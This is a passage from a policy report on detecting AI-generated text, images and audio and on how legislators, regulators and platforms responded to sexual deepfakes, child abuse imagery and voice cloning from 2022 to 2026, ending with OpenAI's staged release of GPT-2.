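Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars with two open 7-billion-parameter models, Falcon-7B and a version of it tuned to follow instructions. Binoculars caught more than 90 per cent of text from ChatGPT while wrongly flagging only 0.01 per cent of human text, and it used no ChatGPT weights, probabilities or training samples. This result applies to the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and to people who were not trying to avoid detection. Researchers still use open models this way. *SPADE* (2026), for example, tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT with Falcon, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models.

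### Rebuilding the picture

Image detectors can apply a similar idea by asking a generator to reproduce a suspect picture. Most modern image generators are diffusion models (the name has nothing to do with the spread of technology). They start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, run this process backwards, from the picture to noise, and then forwards again. They measure what has changed:

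DIRE(x) = |x − R(I(x))|

I turns the picture x into noise, and R turns the noise back into a picture. A generated picture should return almost unchanged, because it is the kind of picture a diffusion model makes, while a photograph should change more. A classifier then learns to use these differences to tell generated pictures from photographs. Both I and R run the diffusion model repeatedly, so the method needs a complete model.

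Wang and colleagues reported that DIRE worked well on generators it had not seen. But when Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer ran the published code and models for their paper *AEROBLADE* (2024), DIRE classified almost every picture as generated, including the real ones. They suspect that Wang and colleagues had saved the real training pictures as compressed JPEG files and the generated ones in an uncompressed format. If so, DIRE had mostly learned to recognise file formats.

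AEROBLADE, the alternative that Ricker and colleagues propose, uses only the autoencoder. Generators such as Stable Diffusion remove noise from a small, compressed version of the picture, which saves a lot of computing. The second half of the autoencoder, the decoder, then expands the result to full size. Every picture from such a generator has therefore passed through its decoder. AEROBLADE puts a suspect picture through the whole autoencoder and measures the change:

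Δ(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

The encoder E compresses the picture x, the decoder D reconstructs it, and d measures how different two pictures look to a person. The decoder can reproduce a picture it generated, so that picture changes little, whereas a photograph contains fine detail that the autoencoder cannot reproduce exactly. The detector needs no training, but calculating D(E(x)) requires the autoencoder's weights.

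AEROBLADE also needs the right autoencoder. Ricker and colleagues tested it on 1,000 real pictures and 1,000 from each of seven generators. For pictures from the first Stable Diffusion, average precision was 0.992 with that model's own autoencoder but 0.543 with the one from Kandinsky, another open generator. AEROBLADE therefore tries several autoencoders and uses the smallest change that any of them makes to the picture. With three autoencoders, it caught 96 to 99.9 per cent of the fakes, depending on the generator, while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of real pictures.

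Three of the seven generators were versions of Midjourney, which has not published its autoencoder. AEROBLADE detected their pictures almost perfectly using Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder. Ricker and colleagues infer that the two autoencoders were similar, and they expect such similarities to be common because private developers adopt ideas from open models. But when Park and Owens tried AEROBLADE on a wider range of generators, it generalised poorly. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) still listed dependence on the chosen model as one of the two main limits of reconstruction methods, along with the computation needed to run a diffusion model.

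Ricker and colleagues also suggest that developers could publish the autoencoder and keep the rest of the generator private. This would give detector builders the part they need without releasing a working generator. Adding the denoising steps to the test did not improve detection, so in this case the full weights would have helped little more.

### Detection outside the laboratory

Detectors that do well on researchers' own samples often fail on material that people actually share. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gathered items that users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, flagged as possible fakes during 2024. It includes 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labelled the items, mainly by tracing original sources and looking for signs of manipulation, and discarded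 any they could not decide on.

Chandra and colleagues then tested three open-source detectors for each medium. They also retrained the detectors on 60 per cent of the collection, tested them on the rest, and compared them with 22 commercial models.

| Medium | Average AUC on the detectors' original tests | Average AUC on 2024 material | Best accuracy after retraining | Accuracy of the best commercial model |
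|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 69% | 82% |

Before retraining, most of the detectors performed close to chance. Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50 per cent for video, 48 for audio and 45 for images, although their individual video scores imply a fall of about 41 per cent. Part of the drop reflects how they collected the material. People tend to submit items they cannot judge themselves, so the collection probably contains more hard cases than ordinary social media does.

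New generators were also part of the problem. Two of the video detectors were about 21 per cent less accurate on clips that appeared to come from diffusion models, such as OpenAI's Sora, than on other clips. Retraining on data that included such clips reduced the gap to about 5 per cent. Other weaknesses had little to do with the generator. Even after retraining, audio detectors did much worse with background music, and video detectors struggled when only some of the faces in a clip were fake.

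None of the commercial models reached 90 per cent accuracy, which Chandra and colleagues estimate as the minimum for trained human analysts. The commercial audio result may overstate accuracy, because the team labelling the recordings used commercial detectors to help with some of them. Chandra and colleagues think the companies' advantage may come mostly from better-chosen training data, since retraining brought the best open-source video and audio detectors to within 3 percentage points of the commercial ones.

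More recent tests have had similar results. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes Chameleon, a benchmark of images shared online that are good enough to deceive people. The accuracy of leading detectors falls towards chance on it. In a benchmark from the identity-checking company Sumsub, simple changes in quality defeated most open-source detectors. Researchers have also begun assembling collections of a million or more video clips that include the output of commercial generators.

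Publishing a detector can make it less effective, because someone making fakes can test them against it before sharing them. Chandra and colleagues worried that people would use their collection to develop fakes that evade detectors, so they gave access only to research institutions and people who could show they worked on detection. But keeping a detector secret also makes its faults harder to find. Ricker and colleagues found the apparent flaw in DIRE because its code, data and models were public.

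### Why rare fakes cause false alarms

When fakes are rare, detection software can flag more real items than fake ones, just as a suspicious listener ends up mostly doubting real people. Suppose a platform checks 10,000 items, of which 1 per cent are synthetic, and its detector catches 95 per cent of the synthetic items and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the real ones. It would flag 95 synthetic items and 99 real ones.

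- Of the 100 synthetic items, it flags 95.
- Of the 9,900 real items, it flags 99.
- It flags 194 items in total, and 95 ÷ 194 is about 49 per cent.

Slightly more than half of the people whose material it flags have done nothing wrong. The general formula for the share of flagged items that are synthetic is:

πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of all items that are synthetic, h is the share of synthetic items the detector catches, and f is the share of real items it wrongly flags.

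When fakes are rare, the share of flagged items that are fake depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 items are fake. At AEROBLADE's 5 per cent false-alarm rate, only about 17 per cent of flagged items would be fake, even if it caught every fake. At the rates Hans and colleagues reported for Binoculars, the figure would be about 99 per cent. A video detector that was right 78 per cent of the time on both real and fake clips would flag 78 fakes and 2,178 real clips, so fewer than 4 per cent of the clips it flagged would be fake. It might still be useful for choosing which clips a human analyst should look at first, but not for removing clips automatically.

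False-alarm rates can also differ greatly between groups. Hans and colleagues cite earlier research in which commercial text detectors wrongly flagged between 48 and 76 per cent of the essays non-native speakers wrote for an English test. A teacher who relied on the advertised average false-alarm rate would wrongly accuse many of these students.

### Watermarks and labels

A developer can add a deliberate trace to a generator's output instead of searching for accidental ones. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the text, picture or sound that suitable software can recognise. A label is information attached to the file, such as a record of which generator made it. Either could produce far fewer false alarms than detecting accidental traces, since a camera or a human writer is unlikely to produce the pattern by chance.

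The developer of a hosted product can watermark every picture before the user receives it, and can also keep a record of outputs and check suspicious material against it later. Hans and colleagues point out that both methods require full control over the generating model.

Users of an open-weight model can skip any separate program that labels its output, such as the one that adds Stability AI's authenticity data. Developers can try to build a watermark into the weights, but users can change those too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that open release fundamentally undermines reliable labelling. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models, co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so the conclusion does not come only from opponents of openness.

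Watermarks in open models can still be useful. Many people use software without modifying it and have no reason to hide that a picture is synthetic. A watermark would identify much of their material, and platforms could label it without accusing anyone. It would be much less useful against fraudsters, who have a reason to remove it. The absence of a watermark would also prove little, because any unmarked picture might come from a modified open model. Laws that require labels have the same problem.

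Open release therefore gives outsiders better tools for finding the traces a generator leaves by accident, but it makes watermarks harder to enforce. A company that hosts its generator can add a watermark, and outside researchers can still train classifiers on the outputs.

### How much of this required open weights

Open weights make the outputs needed to train classifiers cheaper, more varied and easier to control. Park and Owens could not have built their collection without open weights. But Chandra and colleagues substantially improved several detectors using only examples already in circulation, many of which could have come from hosted products. For this kind of detector, open weights sped up the work and widened its range but were not strictly necessary.

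Methods that use probabilities or reconstruction depend more on open models, though often not on the weights of the generator that made the fake. A small GPT-2 helped detect text from a larger one, Falcon helped detect text from ChatGPT, and Stable Diffusion 2 helped detect images from Midjourney. In each case, an existing open model was similar enough to the generator to be useful for detection. This is a good reason to keep some capable models open to researchers, but a weaker reason to publish the weights of every new one. For some purposes, a company could instead return token probabilities through its API or publish only the autoencoder.

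Detectors built from open models may stop working on hosted generators if the hosted designs become less similar to the open ones. AEROBLADE, for example, was almost useless on the first Stable Diffusion's pictures when it had only Kandinsky's autoencoder. The successes with ChatGPT and Midjourney involved versions that were current in 2023, so they are weak evidence about hosted systems in 2026. If newer systems leave different traces, detector builders will need material from those systems, whether weights, selected parts or just outputs.

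Detector builders will also need a new model's output early. Chandra and colleagues had to wait for people to encounter and report fakes before they could retrain detectors on them. A developer could shorten that delay by giving detector builders samples, or private access to the model, before releasing it to anyone else.

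## How institutions responded to image and voice generators, 2022–2026

Detectors can flag a fake picture, but removing it and punishing the person who posted it requires legislatures, regulators and courts, along with the companies that host other people's files. Laws and rulings have dates, so institutional delays are easier to measure than public learning. There are now several years of records on two problems: sexual images made with image generators, and cloned voices used in phone calls.

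Sexual deepfakes and voice cloning both existed before the tools that made them common. People were already swapping women's faces into pornography in 2017. In 2019, an app called DeepNude generated fake nudes from photographs of women, Virginia and California passed laws against sexual deepfakes, and open-source voice cloning was available on the code-sharing site GitHub. The image generator Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, and ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning website in January 2023. Measuring institutions' response times from these two releases understates how much warning institutions had.

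### Child abuse imagery and open models

Stable Diffusion's open release contributed directly to the creation of child sexual abuse imagery, because users could switch off its filter and retrain the model on photographs of a particular person. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such imagery online and works to get it removed, first saw AI-made examples in spring 2023 (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026), about eight months after the release. Later that year, its analysts spent a month investigating one dark-web forum and confirmed that 2,978 of the 11,108 AI images they examined broke UK law (Munoz Aroca, *Global collaboration needed as thousands of AI-generated child sexual abuse images emerge*, 2023). IWF's technology chief said that Stable Diffusion was the main tool the forum's users discussed (DailyAI, *Deep fake images of child sex abuse are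 rising, says new report*).

British law already covered AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers realistic ones, because Parliament extended it to computer-made "pseudo-photographs" in 1994, and a 2009 law covers cartoons and drawings. But someone could legally own a model that another person had retrained to produce such images, as long as they did not use it. In February 2025, the government proposed making it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply such a model. By the second half of 2026, it was illegal to adapt a model for this purpose or pass one on, and developing one carried up to five years in prison, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

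Openness also helped investigators. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory could check LAION-5B, a collection of image links used to train Stable Diffusion, because it was public. In December 2023 he reported that it included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION, which had assembled the collection, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in August 2024. Stability AI had already filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, but nobody could fix the copies of the first Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded.

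Model-sharing websites also changed their rules, mostly under outside pressure. Civitai, which hosts customised image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 when payment companies threatened to cut it off. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* reports that Hugging Face changed its terms after a warning from Australia's online safety commissioner. Such rules make abusive models harder to find, which probably deters casual users more than members of dark-web forums, who can share the files among themselves.

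### Counting the images

IWF counts material that its analysts have seen and judged illegal. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives the figures for 2024 and 2025. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such cases, counts reports from companies and the public. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the totals since 2023.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
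|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWF: reports with realistic AI abuse imagery | 42 | 193 | 491 | – |
| IWF: AI still images | – | about 7,000 | about 4,500 | 6,310 |
| IWF: AI videos | – | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| NCMEC: reports with a link to AI | 4,700 | 67,000 | about 400,000 | – |

The 2023 IWF figure excludes the forum study. The 2024 figure for still images is IWF's two-year total minus the videos and everything from 2025.

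IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the combined total of AI stills and videos rose by only 14 per cent in 2025. Videos went from almost none to thousands, so still images must have fallen by about a third. IWF's analysts believe that offenders moved from pictures to video when several open video models came out that year. IWF also warns that its numbers depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. In the first half of 2026, the count of still images passed the total for all of 2025. AI material remains a small part of the problem that IWF deals with. Its staff confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026), and the 491 AI reports were less than 0.2 per cent of them.

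NCMEC received 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, but Amazon sent 1.1 million of them, and those contained nothing that investigators could act on. Of the remaining 400,000, about 7,000 concerned people who had generated or possessed AI abuse imagery. Another 30,000 concerned people who had tried to generate it by uploading a file and typing a prompt. The largest clearly described group, about 145,000, involved people using AI on an existing abuse file without a prompt. The sixfold rise since 2024 therefore doesn't mean that offenders made six times as many synthetic images.

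These reports also contain little information about open weights. If someone runs a downloaded model at home, NCMEC may hear of it only if they share the results or the police search their computer. Companies often miss AI material on their own services too. They labelled about 11,000 files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000.

### Nudify apps and the Take It Down Act

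Most people who want a fake nude of a classmate or colleague use a "nudify" website or app, which edits an ordinary photograph to make the person look naked, rather than installing a model themselves. Operators seldom disclose which model they run, so it is hard to tell how many depend on open weights. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, mapped 181 such sites and found that they averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026).

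School cases brought the apps to politicians' attention. In September 2023 parents in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had circulated fake nudes of more than 20 local girls. The next month a boy in Texas did the same to 14-year-old Elliston Berry and other girls at her school. Her images stayed on Snapchat for about nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

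The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) explains that a forgery counts only if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from an authentic picture. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child, according to Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now In Full Effect* (2026). The criminal ban applied at once, but websites and apps that carry users' posts had another year to set up a procedure for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026 and had sent warning letters to a dozen websites by the next day, according to Newsroom America.

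Bernardi and colleagues would call the removal duty a remedy. It is useful in a world with open models because it applies whether the image came from a hosted app, a model on someone's laptop or a future generator. But the victim must first discover the picture, and she may never learn of a copy in a private group chat.

Britain made sharing a fake intimate image without consent a specific offence in January 2024. In June 2025, Parliament passed a law that made creating one an offence too, but the government didn't bring that offence into force until early 2026, during the public anger over Grok.

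### Grok and the European ban

In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, found that its chatbot Grok would alter other people's photographs. Someone could reply to a woman's post, ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and get the result in the same public thread. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, according to the news site 444. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from Christmas Day to New Year's Day. More than half of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). The 2 per cent figure is rough because another AI model estimated the ages.

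Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026, gave it four days to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). It could move quickly because the Online Safety Act already required X to assess the risk of illegal content before making a significant change to its service. The Act treats an AI-made picture that someone posts like any other post. However, *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (Mondaq, 2026) notes that the Act does not cover chatbots that serve only one user at a time, do not search several websites, and cannot produce pornography. A model on a person's own computer is presumably even harder to regulate under the Act, since there is no online service involved.

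X announced limits on Grok's editing within days, but Ofcom took much longer. In October 2026 Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence and would decide whether X had broken the law. If it thought X had, it would still have to publish a provisional view and hear X's reply. By then xAI, the company behind Grok, had become SpaceXAI and had stopped British users from generating pornography with the separate Grok chatbot. But according to *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026), Reuters had found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

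The affair had a larger effect on European law. In November 2025 the European Parliament had called for action on nudify apps in a resolution about protecting children. That same month the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package to simplify the EU's AI Act. After the Grok affair, Parliament added a ban on nudification to its version of the package in March 2026. Negotiators reached a deal on the package on 7 May (European Commission, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, 2026), and the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Paul Weiss (2026).

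Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A supplier can break the ban by selling a system for this purpose or by putting one on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it from generating such material, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Using a system to make such images is also illegal. Fines reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Lawyers at Taylor Wessing think the ban could apply to an ordinary image generator if users can predictably get such pictures from it without substantial technical changes. Under that reading, it could cover an open model released with no safeguards. It is less clear whether it would cover a model that produces such images only after someone retrains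 it. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban were still a draft when it took effect, with comments open until January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Misuse of Grok, a hosted product, probably prompted more legislation in a few months than misuse of Stable Diffusion had in three years. Grok's images appeared in public under a famous company's name, and they showed people including Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, as UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions. Regulators also had a company to write to. The people misusing Stable Diffusion worked mostly in private, and Stability AI could not have stopped them by changing its software.

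The European ban and the British offence for abusive models also do not fit easily into the case for release, because both are meant to limit the spread of this capability rather than help society adapt to it. Legislators who had seen the capability in public use partly concluded that fewer people should have it.

### Cloned voices

People began misusing ElevenLabs' voice generator within days of its launch. By the end of January 2023, users of the message board 4chan had used it to imitate celebrities reading out racist abuse, and in response the company limited cloning to paying customers. In February, the journalist Joseph Cox used an ElevenLabs copy of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank, which let customers identify themselves by voice. Lloyds said voice identification was still more secure than methods that rely on what customers know, such as security questions.

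A year later, one case prompted a regulator to act. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received the call in President Biden's voice. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician named Paul Carpenter $150 to make the recording. Carpenter told NBC News that he had used ElevenLabs. Pindrop, an audio analysis company, had independently traced the voice to the same service, and ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible. ElevenLabs also began blocking clones of leading presidential candidates, and it could apply this restriction to every user because it ran the model.

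On 8 February, 18 days after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI voices were "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which already required callers to get consent before playing an artificial or prerecorded voice, with some exceptions. The FCC had been asking for views on AI and unwanted calls since November 2023, so it had done some of the work before the scandal. Its ruling gave state attorneys general a clear basis for suing people who use cloned voices in robocalls.

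The penalties for the New Hampshire calls came mostly from other rules. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number he called from, and the phone company that carried the calls settled for $1 million. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. He said he had meant the calls as a warning about AI.

The ruling does little to prevent fraud. A criminal who calls a grandmother using a clone of her grandson's voice is already breaking the law, and a rule about consent is unlikely to stop him. Investigators in the New Hampshire case could find the caller through the phone companies, but a foreign fraud ring is harder to trace.

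Nobody has a reliable figure for how much money people lose to scams that use cloned voices. Americans reported losing about $2.7 billion to impostors in 2023 and $2.95 billion in 2024, according to the FTC, but those totals also include scams that used emails, texts or real voices. Voice cloning could be a serious new problem or a minor one, and the 9 per cent rise would fit either. Individual losses can be huge. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about $25 million to criminals after a video meeting in which the other participants were fakes of his colleagues.

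Banks have been slow to change. In July 2025, more than two years after Cox's experiment, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity when customers moved money. A bank can stop accepting voiceprints without waiting for a legislature. Hosted voice tools also changed little. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful barrier to copying another person's voice. Some asked users only to tick a box. In September 2026, the FTC was still asking the public whether its rule on impersonating businesses and government needed updating to deal with online platforms.

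### Labels and records of origin

Governments also turned to labelling, which can help with any synthetic material, sexual or not. China was first, publishing draft rules on what it calls deep synthesis in January 2022, seven months before Stable Diffusion's release. The rules came into force in January 2023 and required providers to label content that might mislead the public. More detailed measures, in force since September 2025, require a notice that people can see or hear and a hidden record in the file, which online platforms have to check for.

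The European Commission proposed transparency duties in April 2021, also before the release. They became Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires providers to add machine-readable marks to synthetic text, sound and pictures, and requires most people who publish deepfakes in a professional capacity to disclose them. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to UA.News' *EU bans non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Fines for breaking these duties reach €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

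The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from Article 50 or the list of banned practices. The developer of an open image generator must therefore mark its output like any other developer, but users can often remove the mark. California passed a law in October 2025 that would forbid websites, from January 2027, from knowingly offering for download a generator that does not add such marks.

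Industry had its own standard before any of these duties applied. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity in 2021 and published the first version of its specification in January 2022. A camera or editing program that follows the specification attaches a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed. A newspaper can use this record to show that a photograph is genuine. But adoption is voluntary, and many websites strip the record when a user uploads the file.

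### How long each response took

The table shows the rounded number of months from first wide availability to each later step. Two rows repeat a response but count the months from the scandal that triggered it.

| Response | Clock starts | First reports of harm | Rule adopted | Duty enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence for abuse-image models | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 8 | after 30, when the bill appeared | about 48 |
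| US removal duty for intimate images | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 14 | 33 | 45 |
| EU ban on nudification | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 13 | 47 | 51 |
| The same ban | Grok's photo editing, December 2025 | under 1 | 7 | 11 |
| US consent rule for AI voices in robocalls | ElevenLabs, January 2023 | under 1 | 12 | 12 |
| The same rule | New Hampshire calls, January 2024 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
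| China's first labelling rules | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | – | 3 | 5 |
| China's detailed labelling measures | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | – | 31 | 36 |
| EU marking duty, new systems | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | – | 23 | 47 |

The reports of harm for the American and European image laws are the school cases of autumn 2023, and earlier ones certainly exist.

The FCC needed only weeks because Congress had passed the relevant law in 1991. The offence, penalties and enforcers were already in place, so the agency only had to decide that a cloned voice counted as an artificial one. Ofcom could open its investigation of X in a week for the same reason. But an old law covers only what its wording allows, and applying it to a particular company still takes time, as Ofcom's unfinished case shows. British regulators also fined the operator of one nudify site, Undress.cc, £50,000, according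 to Biometric Update, but the offence was failing to check that visitors were adults.

To pass a new statute, legislators must define the banned conduct and win a majority, and companies usually need time to prepare. The Take It Down Act's removal duty took effect 45 months after Stable Diffusion's release. About 22 of those months passed before anyone introduced the bill, Congress took 11 to pass it, and platforms had 12 to prepare. Legislators might have shortened the initial 22 months by acting on the deepfakes of 2017 to 2019. But hasty drafting can leave a law open to legal challenge. Minnesota banned nudification technology, and xAI sued to block the law in 2026. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns the apps but argues that the law's wording is far too broad to survive in court.

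The EU passed its ban unusually fast because a suitable bill was already moving when the Grok scandal broke. China responded quickly because officials had drafted its early rules before the generators became popular, not because of experience with Stable Diffusion. Only the British offence for abusive models is plainly a response to what people did with open weights. ElevenLabs and Grok, which prompted the robocall ruling and the EU ban respectively, are both hosted services.

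### Whether the harm fell

On the first day of the European ban, nine of the ten nudify sites with the most EU visitors were still online, according to an analysis by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation and the publication Indicator, reported by the Green party (Grüne, 2026). The ten sites had received about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The researchers uploaded a realistic AI-made picture of a person to each site. Every site accepted it, and five returned a nude for free. According to UA.News, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed a regulator to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

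The law's first day is too early to judge whether it works. The same analysis also identified outside companies through which the law could be enforced. All ten sites used the internet company Cloudflare, eight let people log in with a Google account, and at least five accepted payment through companies such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. On that first day, the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about nudify apps on their services. Pressure from regulators has worked within individual countries before. A company with three widely used nudify services withdrew from Australia after the regulator there warned it. The services had been getting about 100,000 visits a month from Australians. Undress.cc blocked British visitors soon after Ofcom began investigating it. Both companies could still serve people elsewhere, and determined users can disguise their location.

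The available counts of harm mostly went up. Children in the UK made 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software, and the count may have risen partly because more children learned that they could report them. The rise also doesn't show that the laws failed, because the numbers might have risen faster without them. There is no good comparison of places with and without these laws, and no published measure of how many images have been removed under the American removal duty.

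Open video models spread in 2025, and the Internet Watch Foundation's count of AI-generated child sexual abuse videos rose from 13 to 3,443. That year, the British offence covering AI models made to produce abuse material was still a bill, the deadline for American platforms to start removing nonconsensual intimate images had not yet arrived, and the European ban did not exist.

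## Hosted products, staged release and open weights compared

The American ruling on robocalls and the European ban on nudification both followed misuse of hosted products, so society may not need open release to adapt. Open release may still contribute something that hosted products cannot.

A developer can host a model, publish its weights at once, or release it in stages. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and has hosted ChatGPT for the general public since 2022. Both cases have a long public record, although OpenAI wrote much of it.

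### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI first described GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the weights of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. It released a version less than a tenth of the size instead.

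OpenAI knew that other groups had the skill to reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, and to give researchers more time to discuss how to publish such systems. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure it was right. In May it published a larger version and named the approach staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

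| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, and private access to the two largest for partners |
| August | 774 million | A standard legal agreement for sharing models privately |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2 text, and notes on the model's biases |

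OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. Synced (2019) covered the final release on the day.

By August, four universities were studying both the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and the unreleased full model. Cornell tested how readily people believed GPT-2's output. The Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use the model, and the University of Oregon looked for biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors of machine-written text still worked on versions of GPT-2 retrained on specialised material, and whether a detector for one model worked on another.

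Cornell researchers first found that 72 per cent of one group of readers considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. The researchers later asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of the model out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The first doubling in size added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19, which made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model.

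Middlebury's researchers retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material, and showed that it could produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working detection system would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate, so it recommended using the detector only alongside human judgment and information about where a text came from.

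OpenAI found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but it found no code for either and no actual cases. In November it concluded that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also acknowledged that it could not know about every threat, and it had to rely largely on what people did or discussed in the open. GPT-2 was also a weak tool for fraud because its longer texts often drifted into nonsense. The finding suggests that publishing GPT-2 did little harm, but it doesn't show whether releasing it in stages over nine months prevented any.

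The delay produced useful work, and outsiders got the partners' studies, a detector, and about 250,000 sample texts for each model and setting. But the people who prepared were mainly specialists. OpenAI's updates contain much less about the editors, teachers and mail providers who would have to deal with machine-written text. The episode is good evidence that a developer can use the time between releases for research, but much weaker evidence that the wider public adapts in that time.

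OpenAI also controlled less of the schedule than the table suggests. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some developers, including Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, voluntarily held back their own large models, but others had released larger language models by November. OpenAI stuck to its plan partly to give future developers a complete example of a staged release.

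OpenAI could not withdraw the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 once people had it, but it could decide not to publish the next one. In August 2019, it said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version or a partner's findings might change its plans. The following year, it hosted GPT-3 instead of releasing it openly. OpenAI later told the NTIA that hosting felt "inherently safer" because it was hard to predict how people would use the model, and a developer cannot adjust access to an open one.

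### The argument over GPT-2 in 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI gave a new account of the episode in its statement on safety and alignment. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, and that the only way to practise for this was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2. It said it now expected gradual progress and had therefore adopted iterative deployment.

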